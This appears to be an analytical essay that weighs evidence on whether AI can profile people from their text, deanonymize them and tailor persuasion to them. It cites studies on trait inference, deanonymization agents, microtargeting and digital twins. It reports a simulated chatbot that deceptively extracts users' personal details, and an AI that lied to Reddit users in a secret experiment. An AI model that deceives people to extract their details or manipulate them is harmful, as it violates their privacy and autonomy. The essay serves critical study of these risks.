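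Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predictions and questionnaire scores, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 for openness to experience and lower for the other traits. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reported an average correlation of 0.56 for a computer using likes, compared with 0.49 for people's Facebook friends. If scores follow a bell curve, the computer would correctly pick which of two random people scored higher about 69% of the time, and a friend about 66%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had 227 likes.

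The comparison somewhat favoured the computer. The researchers scored both sides by how closely they matched the person's own answers to 100 questions, and the computer had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. The friends answered only ten questions about the person, which gives a less precise measurement. But the computer's judgements also predicted things outside the questionnaire, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, better than the friends' judgements did, and for some outcomes better than people's ratings of themselves.

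A persuader could also guess a lot from age and sex alone, so the value of digital traces depends on what they add. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, tested this with 2,623 Americans. Likes and status updates explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income beyond demographic facts, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

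### Why high accuracy can carry little information

A model that is right about 88% of pairs can still be wrong about most of the men it flags as gay, because its accuracy on those men also depends on the **base rate**, which is how common a trait is among the people in question. In the Facebook sample, 4.3% of the men were gay. If the model's scores follow bell curves, 88% on pairs corresponds to classifying about 80% of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 men, it would then flag 34 of the 43 who are gay and 191 of the 957 who are straight, so only 15% of the men it flagged would be gay.

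The general rule is

*odds after the prediction = odds before × (share flagged among people with the trait ÷ share flagged among people without it)*

Here the odds before the prediction are 43 to 957, or about 1 to 22. Multiplying them by 80 ÷ 20 = 4 gives about 1 to 5.6, which is the same 15%. The prediction makes the trait about three and a half times as likely, so it carries information, but acting on it would usually be a mistake. Answering "straight" every time would be right for 95.7% of the men but would carry no information.

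Common traits have the opposite problem. Among the volunteers who listed either Christianity or Islam as their religion, 90% were Christian. The model correctly told the Christian from the Muslim in 82% of pairs, which corresponds to classifying about 74% of each group correctly. A prediction of "Christian" would raise the probability that someone was Christian from 90% to only about 96%, so a campaign that had assumed everyone was Christian would learn almost nothing from it. When the model predicted "Muslim", the person would still be Christian about three times out of four.

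### Language models reading Reddit

Kosinski and his co-authors needed thousands of people with known traits to train their model. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that a general-purpose language model can skip this step. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes of each user. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best of the nine, got 85.5% right with its first guess:

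| Attribute | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 identified a writer's city as Melbourne from a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there.

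The researchers worked out the right answers by reading the comments, with help from search engines and the names of the forums, neither of which GPT-4 had. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who could be wrong. They counted only answers they were fairly sure of, which left 1,066 out of a possible 4,160, or about two attributes per person. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The experiment shows that a model could do the work of a patient investigator, at about a hundredth of the cost by the researchers' estimate, but not that GPT-4 could correctly fill in all eight attributes for a typical user.

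All nine models are now obsolete. Larger models did better (the smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%), so current models can probably infer more. But later tests often used models well behind the best of their time. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in their profiles. Staab's method got 92.1% of these right, although an age range counted as correct if it included the true age. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), models averaged 86.8% on gender but 38.9% on age, which had many more possible answers.

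### What a chat history reveals

Zaman and Garimella studied people's conversations with chatbots. This is closer to what the forecasters have in mind than studying Reddit comments, because a chatbot's owner has its users' chats. They removed every message in which their software detected people describing their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to infer three attributes of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and fall when the model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others.

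| Attribute | Always giving the commonest answer | Simple statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama was very good at guessing users' countries but barely better than the simple model at guessing their ages. Its results imply that it guessed gender correctly for about 76% of users, compared with about 66% if it had answered "man" every time.

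Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was male or Western, fluent English as a sign of living in America, and modern interests as a sign of youth. It recognised only half of the women as women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. A persuader who relied on these profiles would tailor many messages to traits the recipient doesn't have, most often when the recipient doesn't fit the stereotypes.

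Zaman and Garimella also tried to infer details about 212 of the Indian users that would be more useful to a political persuader. From their chats, Llama scored 0.52 on how they had voted in 2024 and 0.56 on income. It scored 0.71 on religion, but answering "Hindu" every time would score the same if about 80% of the participants were Hindu, as in India as a whole. Google searches revealed less than chats about voting (0.46) but more about income and religion.

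### Personality, values and reasons

Knowing a person's age and country is of limited use in changing their mind. Barnes thought the useful thing to know was how a person's beliefs depend on one another. Personality and values are closer to that kind of knowledge, but models are much worse at inferring them than age or country.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three language models. The highest correlation between a model's estimates and people's questionnaire scores was 0.27, which would let a model correctly pick the higher scorer of two people about 59% of the time. A meta-analysis described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found that older statistical methods achieved average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 using traces on social media. The comparison is a little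 unfair to the language models, which had no training on people with known scores and included the small GPT-4.1 Mini. A stronger model with years of conversations might do considerably better.

A high accuracy score can overstate how much a model has inferred about a person's values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model predicted from casual chats how people would answer a questionnaire about 19 values. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, its predictions were within two steps of the person's answer 98.4% of the time. But it scored only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance. This is what you'd expect if nearly everyone gives similar answers. The questionnaire also measured this value poorly, because people's answers to its different questions about the value weren't consistent with each other. The model did better on the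 freedom to choose one's own actions, with a corrected score of 0.32.

The same study contains a hint that models can pick up doubts. One participant, who had talked about his choice to do a PhD, admitted that a deep-down wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat". He thought the model sometimes captured his real position better than his own answers did. This is weak evidence that the model was right, because it is one person's reaction and people also recognise themselves in horoscopes.

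Other papers also give evidence that text contains information about the writer's values. *Whose Values?* (2025) presents value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users, built from 11.4 million comments. Users with less similar profiles disagreed with each other more. *EAVIT* (2025) reports that values inferred from text agreed well with questionnaire answers, but the subjects were characters played by GPT-4. A model told to express certain values probably does so much more obviously than a real person would.

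None of these studies tested whether a model can infer why someone holds an opinion, which is the knowledge Barnes's argument most depends on. Those reasons are probably harder to infer than age. A person might oppose a road charge because of their mother, their job or a grudge against the council, and their messages about other subjects may contain no clue to the reason.

But a chatbot can ask people for personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated one that pretended to make friendly conversation while trying to discover where its users lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the chatbot was right 59.2% of the time, although the users had instructions not to reveal these things. Real people might be more or less careful. A chatbot might not need to deceive people to learn about their opinions, since participants in the British experiments of 2025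 wrote down their reasons when the researchers asked.

### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

People often discuss their doubts under a pseudonym. Those posts are of little use for persuading a particular person unless somebody can link them to that person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can make that link, using newer models than the studies above did, including GPT-5.2.

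The researchers first selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. AI agents that could search the web identified 226 of the users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they required 99% of the proposed matches to be correct, AI found 45.1% of the true matches. An older method without a language model found 0.1%. AI found only 2.8% at the same standard when matching people across Reddit's film forums by their opinions of films. At a looser standard of 90%, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

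Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than those who care about staying anonymous. Everyone in these tests also had a match to find, which usually won't be true in practice. The researchers calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, AI could still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of the matches it proposed being correct.

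That calculation assumes an error rate that the test was too small to confirm. To be right so often when matches are so rare, the AI could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no true match. The test included just 5,000 such people. Even if the AI made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be several hundred times higher than one in a million, and nearly all of its matches would then be wrong.

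### What anonymization achieves

Removing names and places from text reduces a model's ability to infer personal details but doesn't eliminate it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft, which deleted every location it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. For the attributes that human readers had found easiest to spot, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the hardest, it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, though those percentages are consistent with a change from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 13.

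Editing a few revealing posts might protect privacy better than deleting names everywhere. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o cite the comments it based each inference on, typically about 3% of a person's total. From those comments alone, it could infer the person's age or sex 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments. Removing the cited comments also reduced its accuracy much more than removing random ones. But other comments may contain the same information, so editing a few posts doesn't guarantee privacy.

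People can't easily choose the right posts to edit without such help. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants tried to judge what a model could infer from a text. They did best with location, but usually failed to notice when a text revealed the writer's occupation. AI companies could make their models refuse to profile people, but in 2023 Google's models refused only 10.7% of Staab's requests and Meta's refused none. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting misuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

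All these defences protect text from strangers, but they would do little against the agent Amodei describes, because a personal assistant reads the original conversation before anyone can anonymize it. Its users could protect themselves only by telling it less or choosing a company that deletes what they say.

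## What tailoring a message to the individual adds

An assistant that knows its user well still has to turn that knowledge into a better argument. To see what the knowledge is worth, compare the tailored messages with the best message the persuader could have sent to everyone:

*value of tailoring = average effect when each person gets their own best message − average effect of the best single message*

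In a hypothetical example, a city wants to win over two equally large groups of drivers. One group worries about money and the other about getting to work on time. Message A is about cost and message B is about congestion.

| Message | Effect on the money group | Effect on the time group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| B | 8 points | 10 points | 9 points |

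A persuader who knows everyone's group can move everyone by 10 points, which is 1 point more than sending either message to everyone. If the profiles are right for only 75% of people, the other 25% get the wrong message and move by 8 points. The average is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5, and the gain falls to half a point. Profiles that are right half the time add nothing, and less accurate ones make tailoring less persuasive than sending everyone the same message.

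Tailoring adds less when the groups are unequal in size. If 90% of drivers belong to the money group, sending everyone message A moves them by 9.8 points on average, and perfect profiles could add only 0.2 points. If the profiles were right for only 75% of each group, a persuader who relied on them would average 9.5 points, which is worse than ignoring them.

In this example, people who get the right message move 2 points more than people who get the wrong one, which is twice what the city gains by tailoring. Several of the studies that favour tailoring also compare well-matched messages with badly matched ones, which can overstate the benefit.

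### Large experiments that found small gains

The British experiments of 2025 are the largest test of tailoring in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data:

- They added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal data. This included the rating, the explanation and nine further items about the person.
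- They gave the same data to the reward model that chose between possible replies, in a random half of conversations.

Personal data added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The gain is probably real but small compared with the average conversation's effect of 9.4 points. Going by the trends in the same experiments, a model could gain as much by making one or two more factual claims, or by using slightly less than twice the training compute.

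An earlier experiment with single messages found no gain from tailoring. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for individual Americans using up to nine of their traits. Other participants got an untailored message or one tailored to traits they didn't have. The effects below are in percentage points relative to a control group.

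| Issue | Tailored to the person's traits | Tailored to the wrong traits | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The average difference between tailored and untailored messages was not statistically significant, but on China and NATO the tailored ones did significantly worse. On NATO, messages tailored to a reader's actual traits beat messages tailored to the wrong traits by 4.7 points, so GPT-4's use of the data evidently made a difference to readers, though untailored messages did better still.

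Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The strongest arguments on an issue may not depend on who is reading. GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have captured the typical view of a group, such as Democrats, but written as if every member held it, which could put off members who didn't.

Knowing more traits didn't clearly help either. Each additional trait was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. If that figure is accurate, going from one trait to nine would add about a point.

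### Choosing adverts by measured responses

Ben Tappin and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by choosing between existing adverts. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first watched video adverts for either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or joined a control group that got only basic information. A statistical model learned from their answers which adverts worked on which kinds of people. The researchers then tested its choices on more than 5,000 new participants. They needed new participants because some adverts will have looked best for a group only by luck, which won't repeat with new people.

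Adverts matched to one of a person's traits, such as their political party, could be 70% more effective than the best single advert shown to everyone. The absolute gain may still be small. If the best single advert moved opinion by 2 points, for example, the targeted ones would move it by 3.4. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Using two, three or four traits was no better than using one. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks targeting is often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control".

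These results may differ from those of the GPT-4 experiment because Tappin's model had data on how thousands of similar people had responded to each advert, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what someone with certain traits would find convincing. Tailoring may therefore need feedback as much as personal data. Kokotajlo imagined something similar, a system that learns from millions of conversations. Rand points out that feedback is scarce in politics, because a campaign rarely learns whose vote it changed, whereas a company advertising gadgets soon learns who bought one.

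*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* tested messages from GPT-3, a much older model, on immigration and one other topic. Most of its AI treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, but tailored messages weren't demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one. The study also found no clear advantage for conversation over a fixed message, though the far larger British experiments later found one. It may have been too small to detect gains of this size, in which case it provides little evidence about tailoring.

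### Matching adverts to personality

The most famous evidence for tailoring comes from advertising. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), a 2017 study by Matz and colleagues found that behaviour changed substantially when appeals fitted people's psychological traits. The study measured what people did when shown real Facebook adverts, which is more convincing than asking whether they like an advert.

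The main criticism is that Facebook's software, rather than chance, decided who saw which advert. The software shows an advert to the members of the target audience who seem most likely to respond, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different people. Suppose a cosmetics company aims a lively advert and a quiet one at extroverts. If the software shows the lively one to keener shoppers, that advert will sell more even if extroverts don't prefer it.

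Later experiments avoid this problem by controlling who sees which message. According to Meguellati and colleagues, Matz's group found in four studies published in 2024 that ChatGPT's messages did better when they fitted people's psychological profiles. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reports four studies, in which people found political adverts more persuasive when the adverts matched their personalities. The effects were small. In a simulation based on them, if perfectly matched adverts replaced ones of middling fit, 2,490 more people in every 100,000 would find the adverts persuasive. If they replaced the worst possible matches, the increase would be 11,405.

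Those figures overstate what tailoring could do for a campaign, because they compare a well-matched advert with a worse match. A campaign that can't tailor wouldn't deliberately send people the advert that suits them least. The figures also count people who rate an advert above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, and someone can rate an advert highly without changing their vote.

Warnings don't seem to remove the advantage. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-ups saying that an advert might be targeting their personality. According to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, targeted adverts still seemed more persuasive in all three studies (1,767 participants in total). Here too, the studies measured how persuasive the adverts seemed.

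Meguellati and colleagues compared AI with human experts at writing adverts. In one study, both wrote for particular personality traits, and people preferred the AI's advert 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study, both used general techniques such as citing an authority, and people preferred the AI's advert 59.1% of the time. This shows that AI can have a clear lead over human experts without knowing anything about its audience. The second study also used images and different participants, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is better at general appeals than at personal ones.

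### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people each debated a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

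The table compares the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate to the odds for people who debated a human without the data. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Opponent | Without the six facts | With the six facts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Starting point for comparison | −15.7% (−42.2% to 23.0%) |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%) | +81.2% (26.0% to 160.7%) |

The experiment's best-known result, the 81.2% increase, compares GPT-4 *with* personal data against humans *without* it, so it combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of the data. The figure is also an increase in odds, which sounds larger than the change in the number of people. If 30% of participants reached a certain level of agreement after debating a human, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise that to about 44%.

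Giving GPT-4 the personal data raised the odds by 48.7% compared with GPT-4 without them, but the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. The paper originally called this difference statistically significant, with a *P* value of 0.04, as did the preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that the value was miscalculated and should be 0.07. They now say that the comparison can't conclusively show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Only 150 people debated GPT-4 with the data and 150 without, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

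Later papers often misdescribe the comparison behind the 81.2%. Dalmiere and colleagues cite it as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data," without mentioning that this persuader was human, and describe a consensus that personalization is decisive. They personalized the texts of every model they tested, so their own experiment can't show what personalization added. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* puts GPT-4's advantage at 87% and claims it held even when the human had the same information, which isn't the comparison that produced the 81.2%.

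The experiment by Salvi and colleagues better supports Hinton's claim, which compares an AI and a person who can both see their target's Facebook page. Personal data seemed to help GPT-4 but not the human debaters. The data multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.49 and the humans' by 0.84, a ratio of about 1.8. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts that ratio between 1.0 and 3.1, which is right on the edge of statistical significance.

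Two features of the debates make it hard to apply the result elsewhere. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't use the many facts that seem to have made later models so persuasive. A well-chosen argument may matter more when there is room for only one. Participants also had to argue for their assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to end up more attached to it. Amodei's agent wouldn't normally first ask its user to defend the opposite view.

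### When the profile is wrong

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested tailored charity appeals. In two experiments with a total of 1,300 Americans, each participant read six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The posts, written by people or GPT-4.5, were generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

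In the first experiment, posts that fitted the reader raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they raised more. Readers gave them 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked in the second experiment because the human writers wrote for people like themselves. That can't explain any gain for GPT-4.5, whose posts were the same in both experiments. The researchers found no significant difference between AI and human posts in how much tailoring helped, so it is unclear what changed between the experiments, and the different results could be due to chance.

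False profiles did the clearest harm to the AI's posts. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but gave the mismatched ones only 4.55. Mismatched posts still raised almost exactly as much in donations as generic ones in that experiment (11.0% of the bonus), although they had raised less in the first.

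These mismatches were extreme because the false profiles reversed a reader's sex, politics and religiosity all at once, and usually their age too. Real profiles would more often get just one trait wrong, though the errors would mostly affect people who don't fit the stereotypes that models such as Llama rely on.

The secret Zurich experiment on Reddit might have shown whether tailoring works on people who haven't signed up for a study. But the researchers decided not to publish it after an outcry over the lack of consent, so nobody can properly check how much of the AI's success came from tailoring and how much from its lies.

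### Knowing someone's traits or answering their reasons

Traits help a persuader mainly as clues to a person's reasons, and they are poor clues. In the earlier example of the two groups of drivers, knowing someone's age might let the city guess correctly 60% of the time whether they care more about money or time. Tailoring by age would then gain 0.2 points instead of the full 1. If the city also has to guess whether each person is young or old, and is right 75% of the time, it will pick the right message for only 55% of people and gain 0.1 points. The city could get most of the full point by asking people why they object.

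The best-known experiments in which AI answered people's own reasons are about conspiracy theories. In experiments published in 2024 by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, believers explained a theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then spent three rounds arguing against what they had written. According to Caffier and colleagues' summary, belief fell by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* adds that the effects lasted even among the most committed believers.

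The 20% is the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much would have remained if GPT-4 had given everyone who believed the same theory the same well-researched rebuttal. The result may still be proof that personalized argument works, as many people take it to be. The 2026 experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues don't settle the question, because they tested whether AI can promote conspiracy theories as well as refute them.

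In the first of the British methods, the model received the participant's own explanation before the conversation began. The gain was less than a point, as with the other two methods. Models that weren't given the explanation could still learn it during the conversation, probably from the participant's first reply or two, so the experiment measured only the benefit of knowing someone's reasons a few minutes early.

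In the British experiments, conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than fixed messages. That gap is a rough upper limit on the effect of answering people's reasons, since some of it must come from the conversations' extra length. Answering reasons could have added several times as much as using personal data, or hardly more. To find out which, researchers would need to compare an AI that answers the participant's own objections with one that presents just as many facts in reply to someone else's.

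If answering people's reasons is what matters, the forecasters' case depends less on years of personal records, because an AI can get much of the benefit by asking a stranger for their reasons in one conversation. Stored knowledge would matter most for reasons people don't volunteer, such as being unable to afford the charge, which they may be embarrassed to admit.

### Thin profiles and single sessions

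Amodei could reply that none of these experiments tested anything like the agent he describes. The persuaders knew very little about each person and met them once. The last column compares each persuader with the same kind of persuader lacking the data:

| Study | What the persuader knew | Contact | Gain from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine traits | One message | −1.4 points, not significant |
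| Tappin and colleagues | One to four traits | One video advert | Up to 70% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial rating and reasons, plus nine items in some experiments | One conversation | 0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six traits | One debate | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues | Four traits | One short post | None in one experiment, 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus in the other |

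This is a good reply. Psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz similarly warned against treating the GPT-4 experiment as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They expected later research to find benefits from personalization and had already described their result as a likely lower bound. The models in the table are also old, and even GPT-4.5, one of the newest, dates from early 2025.

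But extra data didn't help much within the range that researchers tested. Tailoring a message to one trait worked about as well as tailoring it to four in Tappin's experiment, and to nine in Hackenburg and Margetts's. Anyone who expects a few thousand data points to transform persuasion has to assume they would contain a different kind of information. That is plausible for years of private conversations, which might reveal whose advice a person takes or what they regret, but much less so for the commercial profiles that Susser and colleagues described, which contain many more facts of the kind that has already proved weak.

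In a small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot a different kind of information: users' heart rate and pupil size. Twenty-four people each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that took these measurements. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after every reply and adjusted its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had their data and 2.33 when it didn't.

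The chatbot also shifted opinions more when it had the measurements, by an additional 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 9.5 points out of 100. The interval runs from about 1 to 18 points out of 100, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Along with the data, the chatbot received different instructions, which told it to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions as a result, and that change in style might have shifted opinions even without the measurements. The finding is weak evidence until researchers repeat the study with many more people and the same instructions in both conditions.

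These studies also don't test compounding, the claim that a more capable model gains more persuasive power from the same personal data. Most used one model, and comparing results across them doesn't work because the studies differ in their topics, data and measures of success.

The British experiments come closest to testing whether stronger models benefit more from personal data. They included models from half a billion parameters up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and randomly assigned which conversations used personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the benefit separately for open models and for the developers' own models, which were stronger on average, and found similarly small gains of no more than a point. It is therefore unlikely that personal data helped the stronger models of early 2025 much more than the weaker ones. The main paper doesn't report whether the benefit grew with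 model size, but the researchers have published the data needed to check.

Weak compounding would be hard to rule out even then, but it wouldn't be enough for Amodei's prediction. The 0.43 points are about 5% of the average effect in those experiments. His prediction requires that percentage to rise, either because stronger models find more in the same data or because they can draw on years of conversations. Testing this would require comparing several current models of different strengths, with and without long chat histories from people who agreed to share them.

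## Whether predicting a person gives the power to change their mind

An AI with years of someone's conversations might become very good at predicting what that person will say and do. Hinton assumes that this would also reveal how to influence them, but three different abilities are involved:

- predicting what the person will do
- predicting how a given message would change that
- finding a message that changes it enough

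Anyone can predict the vote of a party official who has voted for the same party for 30 years and is certain to do so again, but no message will change it. A message can also change votes that are hard to predict. Suppose 1,000 undecided voters each have an even chance of voting yes in a referendum, and a leaflet raises everyone's chance to 60%. The leaflet gains about 100 yes votes, although the campaign can predict each person's vote little better than by tossing a coin.

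### Why nobody can observe one person's treatment effect

A treatment effect, as Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, define it, is the contrast between responses with an intervention and responses without it. For a single person, one of those two responses never happens. Here are four invented voters and a campaign that writes only to Ana and Ben:

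| Voter | Vote without a letter | Vote with a letter | Effect of a letter | What the campaign sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Wins him over | Yes |
| Carl | Yes | No | Puts him off | Yes |
| Dora | No | No | None | No |

A real campaign sees only the last column. Ana and Ben both received the letter and voted yes, so the campaign can't tell that the letter changed only Ben's vote. It also can't tell from Carl's vote that a letter would have lost it. Asking Ben for his opinion before and after the letter wouldn't show that the letter changed his mind, because something else that week might have, and the campaign can't rerun the week without the letter.

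Campaigns get round this by estimating effects for groups, a method called **uplift modelling**. They send a message to a random half of a large sample, ask everyone how they will vote, and compare the two halves within each kind of voter. An invented result might look like this:

| Group | Support without a letter | Support with a letter | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 renters | 46% | 52% | 6 points |
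| 2,000 homeowners | 55% | 51% | −4 points |

A model that predicts only how people will vote would pick the homeowners as likely supporters, and writing to them would lose votes. An uplift model would pick the renters. Working America applied the same reasoning in North Carolina when it dropped many white voters from its canvassing list after a test.

The method can't measure the effect on an individual. With 1,000 people in each half of a group, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. If the campaign splits the renters by age and town into groups a tenth of the size, the margin grows to about 14 points. Statistical models can reduce the margin by pooling information from similar groups, but they still estimate an average for people like Ben. Even a precisely measured uplift of 6 points could mean that the letter won over 6 renters in every 100, or that it won over 16 and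 put off 10.

### How a simulation could turn prediction into power

A good enough simulation of Ben would remove this obstacle. An AI could show the simulated Ben a letter, record his vote, reset him and record his vote without it. It could repeat this with thousands of letters and send the real Ben whichever worked best. Kokotajlo argued that human persuaders never get enough attempts to find the version of a strategy that suits a particular target. An AI could make those attempts on a simulation without the target knowing.

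Researchers have already built simple versions of the first step. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), a language model receives facts about a person and their ratings of up to seven earlier messages, and predicts how they will rate a new one. (A persuader would need predictions of the message's effect, not just its rating.)

Simulating a person and searching for messages that persuade them would give an AI power over that person only if the simulation accurately predicts how messages affect them and an effective message exists. The search must also find messages that work on the person and not just on the simulation, and the person must not become suspicious and resist.

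### How well AI can simulate a person's answers

The most encouraging evidence for the argument comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and views. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. The researchers then gave a language model one person's information at a time, without the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person would. They first used GPT-4o, but the results below come from a later analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models.

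| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer every time | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were almost useless, but the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. This supports a reply Amodei could make, that the tailoring experiments used the wrong kind of data. But a small amount of information provided much of the benefit. The model still scored 67.1% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview.

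The extra information did not help predict what people did with real money. In five games that tested traits such as generosity and trust, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the interview and surveys, and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated people behaved more like textbook profit-maximisers than the real ones did. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they report this weakness openly.

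A second large test was much less favourable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested **digital twins**, language models that had each received one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins had done well in an initial test, in which *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reported an accuracy of 71.7%, or 87.7% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on both the twins and their human counterparts, covering subjects from politics to luxury goods and measuring 164 outcomes.

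| What the model knew | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The accuracy score measures how close a prediction is on the answer scale, so even random answers score quite well. Correlation is more informative here because it shows whether a twin captures what distinguishes its human from other people. With a correlation of 0.20, the twins' predictions would correctly identify which of two people scored higher about 56% of the time.

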